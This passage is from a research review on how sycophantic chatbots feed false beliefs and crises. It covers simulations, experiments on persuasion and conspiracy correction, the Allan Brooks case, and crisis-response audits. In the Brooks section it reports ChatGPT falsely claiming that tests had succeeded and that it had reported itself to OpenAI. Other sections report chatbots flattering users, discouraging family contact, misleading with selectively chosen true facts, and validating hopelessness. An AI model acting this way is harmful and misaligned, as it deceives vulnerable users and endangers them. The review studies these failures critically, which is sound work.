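An unlucky start can reverse that. Once her confidence in the falsehood passes about 71%, she voices it so often that a fully sycophantic bot pushes her further toward it on average. A lead of three misleading facts is enough to get her there. If the conversation went on forever, she would have about a 15% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood at some point, compared with less than 1% for a user talking to an impartial bot.

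### The simulations

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They called a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood.

With an impartial bot, the user almost never became certain of the falsehood. With a sycophantic bot that could invent facts, this happened significantly more often even at $\pi=0.1$, and in half of the conversations at $\pi=1$. When $\pi=1$, the bot's reports don't depend on the truth, so the user is as likely to end up certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

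To test whether false information alone could explain these spirals, the researchers added a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every sycophancy rate above zero. The sycophantic bot causes more because the user's opinion affects what it reports, and its report affects the opinion she voices next.

Limiting the sycophant to true statements lowered the rate of spirals, and the paper calls this measure valuable. But the rate still rose with $\pi$, and at $\pi=0.1$ it was already significantly higher than with an impartial bot.

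The simulations show that selection alone can produce a spiral, even in someone who reasons well. They can't show how often this happens in real life, because the researchers chose the simulations' values for convenience and plausibility. The researchers report that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern.

### Selection in experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a similar mechanism and tested it on people. In their analysis, the user has some initial evidence $d_0$ and tells the chatbot a hypothesis. The chatbot replies with an example $d_1$ of the kind that would be typical if the hypothesis were right, and the user treats the example as independent evidence. Averaged over many users, the probability given to any hypothesis $h$ stays the same:

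$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

As a group, the users learn nothing. Each individual, however, becomes surer of whatever hypothesis they happened to start with.

The experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Batista and Griffiths told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. The sequences 8-10-12 and 2-8-14 both follow the rule, but if someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", the first would seem to confirm the guess and the second would refute it.

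| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that followed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To refute the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth version, told to validate participants enthusiastically, had a success rate of 11.8%.

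The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm, and people who talked to it became more confident. Yet the sequences it chose were valid examples of the rule, so a source check would have found no errors. The damage came from not showing participants other sequences.

The gap between confirming and refuting the guess could be due to chance. The gap between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences is much larger, although more people dropped out of the random condition before rating their final confidence. Random sequences also did more to raise doubt than to help participants find the rule, which about seven in ten still missed. A five-minute number puzzle is also very different from a belief that someone has organised their life around.

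Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a truth rule on a more serious subject, conspiracy theories, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. When it argued in favour without a truth rule, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims it made in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief fell to 4.55 points.

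Much of this improvement came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory as instructed. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present accurate information. When it did argue for the theory, the truth rule left 64% of the persuasive effect in place. The researchers describe the chatbot's method as paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. It emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, or placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

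The chatbot in this experiment was instructed to persuade, unlike a sycophantic chatbot, and the participants were unsure rather than deluded. The results support both sides of the argument about grounding. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate prevented a good deal of harm, partly because the true arguments it found sometimes contradicted the position it was meant to promote. But participants still moved toward beliefs that were nearly all false.

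### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies. She doesn't know the value of $\pi$, so she first treats every value as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her estimate of $\pi$ and her belief about $H$.

| Bot | User without a warning | User with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophant that can invent facts | More spirals than with an impartial bot at every rate above 0 | Far fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial bot when $\pi$ is 0.1 to 0.5 |
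| Truthful sycophant | Fewer spirals than with the inventing sycophant, but more than with an impartial bot from $\pi=0.1$ | Fewer spirals than without a warning, but more than with an impartial bot from $\pi=0.2$ |

The warning helped at every sycophancy rate. It worked best against a sycophantic bot that invented information when that bot was extremely sycophantic. The number of spirals fell as $\pi$ rose from 0.6, because the user soon noticed that the bot agreed with everything and stopped learning from it.

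For a warned user, the truthful sycophant caused more spirals than the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect when a bot selects facts than when it invents them. In the worked example, an undecided user voices each opinion half the time. An impartial bot supports the opinion she has just voiced in 50% of rounds, and a fully sycophantic bot that invents facts does so in 100%. A fully sycophantic truthful bot does so in 74%, because sometimes it has no supporting fact to report. Its occasional disagreement makes it look more independent than it is.

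Warnings have also partly worked on people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with chatbots that were trying to change their views. Some participants first read a short notice that a chatbot can have motives other than accuracy and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their attitudes by about 48%. Telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for, in addition to giving them the notice, made no significant difference.

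These chatbots mostly argued against what the participants already believed. A person warned about selective evidence has reason to suspect a chatbot that disagrees with them, and may be less suspicious of one that agrees. Chandra and colleagues mention Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs against OpenAI, and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but their beliefs continued to spiral.

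People are also much worse than the simulated user at working out how reliable a chatbot is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants puzzles in science, logic and probability, then had an assistant argue for an answer to five of them. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

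A person who believes that the neighbours are watching them is not told at the end of the conversation which of the chatbot's replies were correct. They would have to judge its reliability from the replies alone, which Jones and colleagues' participants could not do.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model learns about $H$ only from the bot, but real users also have relatives, doctors, newspapers and search engines. In the worked example, someone talking to a fully sycophantic truthful bot would need 1.4 impartial facts per round from other sources to cancel the drift. If the bot were sycophantic half the time, one every five rounds would be enough. Ordinary contact with other people might therefore stop many spirals early.

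That protection depends on staying in contact with other people. Torres cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice, and several of the suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT discouraged people from confiding in relatives. If it did, the isolation made any one-sided evidence from ChatGPT more persuasive, even though the advice to withdraw contained no evidence about the belief.

Outside sources can be one-sided too. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how people look things up. Participants' search terms tended to reflect what they already believed, though in one study only 8% said they had wanted to confirm their belief. The researchers also randomly assigned people to search for opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics tested, people's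 beliefs after the search leaned toward the phrase they were given. ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect on the four topics tested with it, even though they acknowledged the opposing view.

The correlations between beliefs and search terms were weak, and many searches were neutral. Still, a worried user who checks a chatbot's claim by typing it into a search engine may not get an independent opinion.

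A user can also bring outside evidence back to the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of real conversations, reports that chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's belief. In the simulations, by contrast, the bot cannot weaken a fact that the user has already heard.

### Beliefs with more than two sides

Few real questions have two possible answers and evidence of equal weight. The best evidence that this matters comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which about 1,500 people made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it.

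The chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. But the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings and brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Errors on questions with a correct answer also became smaller. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

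In the worked example, 64% of the truthful sycophant's facts support a false belief, almost the same proportion, yet the user is pushed toward certainty. The measures aren't identical, since Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments over a whole conversation and the participants' leanings weren't necessarily wrong. But the comparison points to a weakness in the simulations, where the user gives every fact the same weight. A person has usually thought of the arguments on their own side, so an argument they had missed can count for more.

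This limits how far the simulated spirals generalise. A mildly sycophantic chatbot that still mentions what the user has overlooked may leave most people better informed, at least about ordinary decisions. But the benefit disappeared when the researchers instructed the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leanings. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the conversations no longer brought people's choices significantly closer together.

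The chats lasted about three minutes, and participants had little reason to defend a leaning they had formed moments earlier. Conversations that end in crisis can last for months and concern the user's own identity. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted statistical models to chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which the user was the main driver, which supports the feedback loop in the simulations. Mehta and colleagues also found that chatbots' earlier messages strongly influenced their later ones, which kept delusions going over long stretches. The simulations don't include this effect, because the simulated bot starts afresh each round.

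Much of what chatbots write in such conversations isn't evidence. In the logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, more than a third of chatbot messages sycophantically summarised what the user had written, and more than a third attributed grand significance to the user. A chatbot can tell someone that their idea could transform a field without selecting any facts about the world.

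### What a balanced-evidence rule would fix

If one-sided selection of evidence causes part of the harm, a developer could regulate which evidence the system selects as well as what it states. A balanced-evidence rule would require the system to search for evidence both for and against the user's belief and report both in the same reply.

Ordinary retrieval can confirm a false belief even if the language model isn't sycophantic. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrongly believes that shark cartilage cures cancer and asks how it stops tumours. A retriever that looks for text similar to the question may return pseudoscientific articles that share its premise. A curated collection would exclude those articles, but the retriever could still pick the passages closest to the user's view.

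Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, use a different mathematical model to show how citations can then make matters worse. Let $L$ be the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the delusional view. Leaving out random variation, it changes over time according to

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\Theta(L)+aL-k_s\mu$$

Here $\Theta(L)$ is the pull of the user's own prior tendencies, $a$ is the strength of the sycophantic feedback, $\mu$ is the authenticity of the evidence, and $k_s$ is the weight given to the cited sources. If the evidence is genuine and doesn't depend on what the user thinks, $\mu$ is a positive constant and the last term reduces delusion, and strong enough evidence can reverse a spiral.

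A truthful sycophant picks its evidence to suit the user. Ghosh and colleagues represent this by setting $\mu=-bL$, where $b$ is a positive constant. The last term then becomes $+k_sbL$, which adds to the feedback, so the false belief grows faster the more weight the user gives to citations. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit the model to data, so it does not show how large the risk is.

If the bot had to report both of its data points, it could not choose which one to show the user. In the worked example, it would then move her 0.40 facts toward the truth in each round, regardless of how sycophantic it was or what view she expressed.

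The rule would have to require a representative sample of the evidence, which isn't always an equal number of points on each side. If the bot always reported one fact for the false belief and one against it, the facts would cancel out and the user would learn nothing. On a question such as vaccine safety, equal treatment would also make a fringe view look respectable. Batista and Griffiths' results fit this distinction, since participants who saw random examples found the experiment's hidden rule about twice as often as those who saw only examples chosen to refute their guesses.

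Designing software to return broader results looks practical. When Leung and Urminsky changed a search engine and a chatbot in this way, people became more willing to revise their beliefs. According to Tulane University's *The silent force behind online echo chambers?*, prompting people to consider other perspectives or run more searches had little effect.

Liu and colleagues go further and train a system to rank documents by how well they withstand a user's bias. They take a question $x$ with a known answer $y$ and rewrite it in $K$ ways, most of which build in a false assumption. Each document $d$ then receives the score

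$$s_d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{I}\left(M(\tilde{x}^{(k)},d)=y\right)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if the language model $M$ still answers the $k$th rewritten question correctly after reading the document, and 0 otherwise. A smaller model learns to predict this score, and the system declines to answer if no document scores well enough. Liu and colleagues report that the system beat standard retrievers on misleading questions.

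The method needs a correct answer to train on, such as who painted the Mona Lisa or who runs Apple. A system trained this way might handle false beliefs about medicines or vaccines well. According to her mother's lawsuit, Alice Carrier had said that crisis lines were unhelpful. A balanced-evidence rule might also have made ChatGPT tell her what research has found about other callers.

A chatbot following the rule has much less evidence to use when a belief concerns the user's private life, as Stein-Erik Soelberg's beliefs about his mother did. Almost all the available evidence comes from the user's messages, and the user has already selected it. The rule also does not control how the chatbot presents what it finds. The chatbot could report a fact against the belief and then explain it away.

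Many crises don't depend on a disputed belief. Someone who plans to die may be right about the debt, the diagnosis or the end of the marriage that led to the plan. A rule requiring a chatbot to consider both sides could be dangerous for such a person, because a chatbot that applied it to the decision itself would have to look for reasons in favour of dying.

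## Whether correct facts change the mind of a person in crisis

Experiments show that correct information can weaken even stubborn beliefs, but they provide less evidence about people in crisis. People who think reliable sources are nearly enough to prevent harm assume that a chatbot harms someone in crisis by giving them a false belief or strengthening one they already have, and that correct information would remove both the belief and the harm.

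### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

According to one influential theory, conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier attempts to correct them had used weak or generic evidence. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to those reasons. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

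The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. It occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In June 2026, the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which describes inconsistent screening of the study's participants and stray rows that a coding error had added to the public dataset. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses included 2,044 believers, and the reduction in belief was still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in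 two independent experiments.

Other experiments have extended the finding. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced such beliefs in a study of 1,224 Americans. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 people in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Conversation reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control groups, one of which had read a fact sheet about the attack. So facts seem to work better when they address a person's own reasons for a belief than when the person reads them in a fact sheet.

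### Whether the facts did the work

A friendly, patient chatbot might change minds through its manner. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* by running two experiments with 2,193 people and changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version | Average fall in belief, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
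| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

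In the first experiment, only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the standard conversation. The model told more stories and appealed more to empathy in that version, but belief fell by only about a third as much. The comparisons could have missed differences smaller than about six points, so the model's manner may still matter a little. These results are the strongest support for the opposing claim, because evidence reduced belief even in a debate, and persuasion without evidence had little effect.

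Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment's standard conversation, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, and only 16.5% of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 23.1% in the second experiment. Among people who called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by an average of 8 points across the versions that used evidence. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less than others.

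The model also had instructions to present evidence against the belief. A chatbot in ordinary use would have to disagree without being told to, and a sycophantic one may pick true statements that support the user. The experiments didn't compare models with and without sources, so they show what accurate counterevidence can do, but not how often retrieval would lead a chatbot to offer it.

### Allan Brooks

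The best-known case of one chatbot correcting a belief that another had encouraged is that of Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number, and it did so correctly. He then remarked that mathematics seemed to take "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that they had exchanged only 36 messages when ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil".

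Over the following days, Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT named it chronoarithmics and suggested it could be worth money. Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy". It wrote code to test the theory on encryption and said the theory had worked. It then urged him to warn governments that their security was at risk, and drafted the messages for him.

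The New York Times obtained the full transcript of more than 3,000 pages. Its investigation, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, found that Brooks had spent 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. The mathematician Terence Tao examined the formulas and programs and was not persuaded. ChatGPT at first wrote real programs, but when these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had succeeded.

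Brooks's older brother told him to snap out of it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in Brooks's suit against OpenAI, quotes ChatGPT's reply when Brooks mentioned this. ChatGPT said that his brother hadn't seen the whole process, listed reasons why Brooks wasn't delusional, and told him that not everyone was ready for what he had found. It had also told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he had begun checking the street before leaving the house.

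Brooks then consulted Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. According to Milton, he did so twice. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory were viable. On 24 May, with almost no response from the experts he had contacted, he opened a new chat and described the discovery as a hypothetical case. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent the next half hour passing each chatbot's answers to the other, until he no longer believed ChatGPT and it admitted that the discovery was not real.

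Several of the false claims that sustained Brooks's belief could have been checked. ChatGPT reported successful tests that had not taken place and said it could keep working while he slept. After he confronted it, it said it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked the company whether ChatGPT could do this, and it confirmed that it could not. A system that had to support each claim with test results or product documentation could have ended the belief early. Brooks's case is therefore much better evidence for grounding than most of the lawsuits.

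The New York Times investigation concluded that Gemini recognised the delusion because it received the whole story at once, in a first message, and had not helped to build it. Better sources don't explain its success, because the same product had praised the theory when Brooks asked a leading question. The newspaper also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation and asked them to continue it. Both confirmed his breakthroughs, much as ChatGPT had. Gemini could judge the story correctly, but whether it did depended on how and when someone asked.

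By then, Brooks was also looking for a way to test the belief. The experts' silence had troubled him, and he had noticed that his earlier questions were leading. His complaint and the New York Times account both leave out Gemini's first answer, which makes the correction look more straightforward than it does in Milton. Nobody can tell whether the sceptical answer would have worked two weeks earlier.

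Losing the belief didn't end the harm. Brooks called the moment "totally devastating" and told ChatGPT that the experience had made his mental health far worse. ChatGPT suggested professional help and gave him a crisis line only after he said this. He later saw a therapist. At the end of 2025 he left his job to work for the Human Line, an organisation whose support group had more than 200 people by January 2026. The public broadcaster Michigan Public (2026) describes the group's members as turning to one another.

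Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. If the therapist is right, Brooks is more like the participants in the conspiracy experiments than like a psychiatric patient. Joe Alary, another member of the group, still believed in a grand theory of physics after a stay in a psychiatric ward. He gave it up when programmers he had hired found nothing of value in his files.

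### Correcting a delusion

Conspiracy theories are mostly about public events, on which a model has plenty of material. It probably has much less on a belief about a single street, such as that the neighbours are poisoning the water. A chatbot could cite the water company's test results, but the delusion may give the person good reasons to distrust the company.

Many clinicians once thought it unwise to address delusions directly. In *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect on delusions?*, Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2015) trace this view to an assumption that delusions are fundamentally different from normal experience and cannot be changed by reasoning. Later surveys suggested that ordinary and psychotic experience lie on a continuum, and from the early 1990s therapists began to question patients' delusions. They still have reason to be careful, since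 openly challenging delusions sometimes made patients defensive in the hospital meetings that Zangrilli and colleagues recorded.

Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis begins with cooperation. The trial protocol *Cognitive behavioural therapy versus supportive therapy for persistent positive symptoms* treats agreement between therapist and patient on a definition of the main problem as necessary for success. According to *A randomised controlled trial of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) for psychosis*, they can then examine the evidence for the patient's belief, look for inconsistencies and other explanations, and design experiments to test it. Patients may not think of other explanations unaided. *A card game for the treatment of delusional ideas* cites a finding that three quarters of 100 people with delusional ideas offered none.

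A therapist might first ask the person who fears the water how frightening the nights have been and what made them suspect the neighbours. This is non-collusive empathy, and it also shows the therapist which evidence matters to the person. They could then agree on a test, and on what each result would mean, before seeing the result. A water report could be very useful at that point. If a chatbot quotes it in its first reply, the person hasn't agreed on what it would mean and can dismiss it.

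Even with this preparation, the effects are modest. *A life more ordinary* puts the effect of earlier forms of this therapy on persecutory delusions at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2019), in *Corrigendum*, describe the therapy's effects as small to medium after correcting errors in their analysis. One likely reason is that evidence is only part of what sustains a delusion. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Change in Delusions* describes models in which both emotion and reasoning shape how delusions develop and persist.

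The Feeling Safe Programme, a newer therapy, addresses more of these causes. *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions* lists modules that patients can choose from, covering sleep, worry, self-confidence, hearing voices and finding safety. The 2021 trial, *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, enrolled people who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months with at least 60% conviction. It randomly assigned 64 to the programme and 66 to befriending, in which the same therapists offered company and conversation. After six months, conviction was about 11 points lower on a 100-point scale with the programme than with befriending.

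Kindness alone therefore helped patients less than a therapy that also worked on the delusion and its causes, which gives some support to the opposing claim. But patients attended an average of 19 sessions, and much of the programme dealt with problems such as poor sleep, which facts about the neighbours would not solve.

### What helps in a suicidal crisis

False beliefs can contribute to a suicidal crisis. Someone may be certain that nothing will ever improve, or that their family would be better off without them. Aaron Beck and colleagues followed 207 patients who had been hospitalized with suicidal thoughts, and reported in 1985 that hopelessness predicted later suicide. Accurate information can weaken some reasons for hopelessness, for instance by showing that an illness is treatable or that a debt has a legal remedy.

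Hopelessness is largely a prediction about one person's life, and no reference work can show that this person will feel better next year. Many suicidal people are ambivalent. Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck described in 1977 how people who had attempted suicide could want to live and want to die at the same time. A helper can strengthen the wish to live, or gain time for it to return, without refuting the person's beliefs. In Thomas Joiner's interpersonal theory of suicide, feeling cut off from others and feeling like a burden to them play a central role. A chatbot might correctly tell a lonely person that others care about them, but a visit from one of those people would probably help more.

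Three programmes illustrate what has reduced suicidal behaviour.

| Programme | Follow-up | With the programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and telephone calls after an emergency visit (Barbara Stanley and colleagues, 2018) | 6 months | 3.0% showed suicidal behaviour | 5.3% |
| Further risk assessment, safety plan and telephone calls after an emergency visit (Ivan Miller and colleagues, 2017) | 12 months | 18.3% attempted suicide | 22.9% |
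| Up to ten sessions of cognitive therapy after an attempt (Gregory Brown and colleagues, 2005) | 18 months | 24% attempted suicide again | 42% |

Only the cognitive therapy trial assigned patients at random, so differences between hospitals or periods may explain part of the other two results. Miller and colleagues also tested a phase in which hospitals screened every patient for suicide risk but did not add the calls. In that phase, 21.5% of participants attempted suicide, which was not significantly different from the rate under usual care.

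The cognitive therapy trial supports working on beliefs. Its therapists helped patients examine the thoughts that had preceded their attempts, and hopelessness was lower six months later. Safety planning seems to work differently. In a 2021 meta-analysis of six studies with 3,536 participants, Chani Nuij and colleagues found that safety plans and similar interventions reduced the risk of suicidal behaviour by about 43% but had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts. A person can apparently become safer before changing their mind, because they have reduced the dangers around them and know whom to call.

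Contact may help even when it contains no information. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom studied 843 people who had refused or dropped out of follow-up treatment after a hospital stay, and sent half of them short letters that expressed concern and asked for nothing. In 2001 they reported fewer suicides in that group over the first two years. Later trials of letters and similar brief contact have had mixed results, so the evidence for this approach is weaker than the evidence for safety plans.

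A grounded chatbot can retrieve the steps of a safety plan, so it could help someone write one at night, when no clinic is open. The programmes also depended on a person phoning a few days later to ask how the plan was going, and retrieving documents about such calls does not replace them.

### Whom the experiments covered

The participants in *Just the Facts* were American adults who had signed up for online surveys, with average ages of 36 and 41. They could describe a conspiracy theory clearly and rated it at least as likely to be true as false. Costello and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks and screened out incoherent or low-effort writing. These precautions are sensible in an online survey, but they may also remove people too distressed to concentrate. The studies of antisemitic theories and of the Trump shooting also dealt with Americans' beliefs about public matters.

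None of these experiments was designed to recruit people with delusions, suicidal thoughts or any other acute crisis, and no published experiment of this kind is known to have been. The researchers measured how strongly participants believed something and did not measure whether they slept, called a relative or stayed safe.

The results probably apply best to someone whose crisis depends on a claim about medicine, science or public events, and who is still willing to have it tested. Brooks fit this description by late May 2025. The results apply much less to someone who has been certain for months that a relative is plotting against them, and hardly at all to someone who already has the facts right about a bereavement or a diagnosis.

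## Why chatbots recognise distress in long conversations and still fail to act

Most recent chatbots respond acceptably when someone says plainly, in a single message, that they are in danger. They do worse when the danger emerges over several messages, or when the person describes it in terms of a delusion. In some of these conversations, the model can identify the person's distress if a researcher asks it to check, but it never suggests help.

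### Single messages

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) audited five models on 2,046 messages from 12 public mental health datasets. GPT-4o mini sorted the messages into "no crisis" or one of six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. Each model then answered every message three times, with no earlier conversation and no special instructions.

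GPT-4o mini also graded the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written by a team that included psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience of mental illness. To earn a 5, a reply to a suicidal message has to be compassionate, check for immediate risk, offer help available where the person lives, ask about a crisis plan and follow up.

| Model | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, suicidal thoughts | Harmful replies, self-harm |
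|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |

The overall figures understate how often the models reply harmfully in a crisis, because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. Without those messages, Grok's rate of harmful replies rises from 2.8% to about 6.4%, and GPT-5 nano's from 0.26% to about 0.4%. All five models handled anxiety crises well, with no harmful replies.

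GPT-4o mini has the lowest average mainly because its replies were formulaic. It often told suicidal users that it was sorry, that it couldn't provide the help they needed, and that they should talk to a professional. More than a quarter of its replies to suicidal messages received a middling score. Grok's harmful replies were a worse kind of failure, since many gave the dangerous information after a short caution.

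Every model had trouble with indirect messages. One user had drafted a farewell letter and asked what else to do before they were gone. GPT-4o mini responded as if they were leaving a job and wrote a checklist for handing over their work. Yet it had labelled the same message as suicidal when its task was to sort the messages.

GPT-4o mini's grades were within one point of the human experts' grades 84% of the time, while two experts' grades were within one point of each other 95% of the time. It gave its own replies the lowest average grade, so there is no sign that it favoured them. But only a score of 1 counts as harmful, so an error of one point can change whether a reply is counted, and the smallest percentages in the table are therefore rough estimates.

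### When the danger emerges slowly

In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra and colleagues gave three open-source mental-health chatbots 50 direct crisis messages. The chatbots offered crisis resources in response to 92%, 88% and 85% of them. When each chatbot then talked to simulated patients, all three missed suicidal thoughts that a patient disclosed indirectly over several turns.

A language model played the patients and tracked scores for their distress, trust and willingness to disclose. At each turn, a search program chose the patient's next move from six options, such as escalating distress, asking for validation or revealing a crisis. The program returned most often to lines of conversation that had already produced serious failures, but it also tried new ones. It found 67 distinct ways for a conversation to go wrong.

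| Type of failure | Number found |
|---|---|
| Validation spiral | 19 |
| Missed crisis | 15 |
| Empathy that becomes mechanical | 12 |
| Excessive intimacy or dependence | 9 |
| Harmful guidance | 6 |
| Small slights that wear away trust | 6 |

A validation spiral starts with an ordinary exchange in which the patient says they feel hopeless and the chatbot replies that this is understandable. The patient feels heard and reveals something worse, which the chatbot also validates. By turns 12 to 15, the patient is more hopeless than at the start, and the chatbot has not suggested any way of coping. In one transcript, the patient says at turn five that everyone would be better off without them. A crisis counsellor would have asked about suicide at that point, but the chatbot answers that it is understandable to feel that way.

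Three mental-health practitioners read a sample of the transcripts without knowing how the software had classified them. All three found the validation spirals concerning, and one said that people who vent without any reframing are "essentially practicing hopelessness".

The figure of 67 doesn't show how often chatbots fail, because the program was looking for failures. With the same computing budget, a random search found 29. In a check against human labels, about 27% of the validation spirals and 18% of the missed crises that the detection software flagged were false alarms.

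The search program could make the patients more distressed whatever the chatbot wrote, so their growing despair is not evidence that validation harmed them. The transcripts are better evidence about the chatbots, which kept replying in the same way while the patients got worse. When Chandra and colleagues added three more models, they found missed crises in all six models and validation spirals in five.

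### The same distress with and without a delusion

Aquilina and colleagues designed the experiment in *Lost in Delusion* to isolate one possible cause of failure. They collected 40 public accounts of chatbots reinforcing delusions and used Claude Opus 4.6 to combine details from them into 30 fictional people. Ten believed they were in a real relationship with the chatbot, eleven that it was sentient or godlike, and nine that they had a divine mission.

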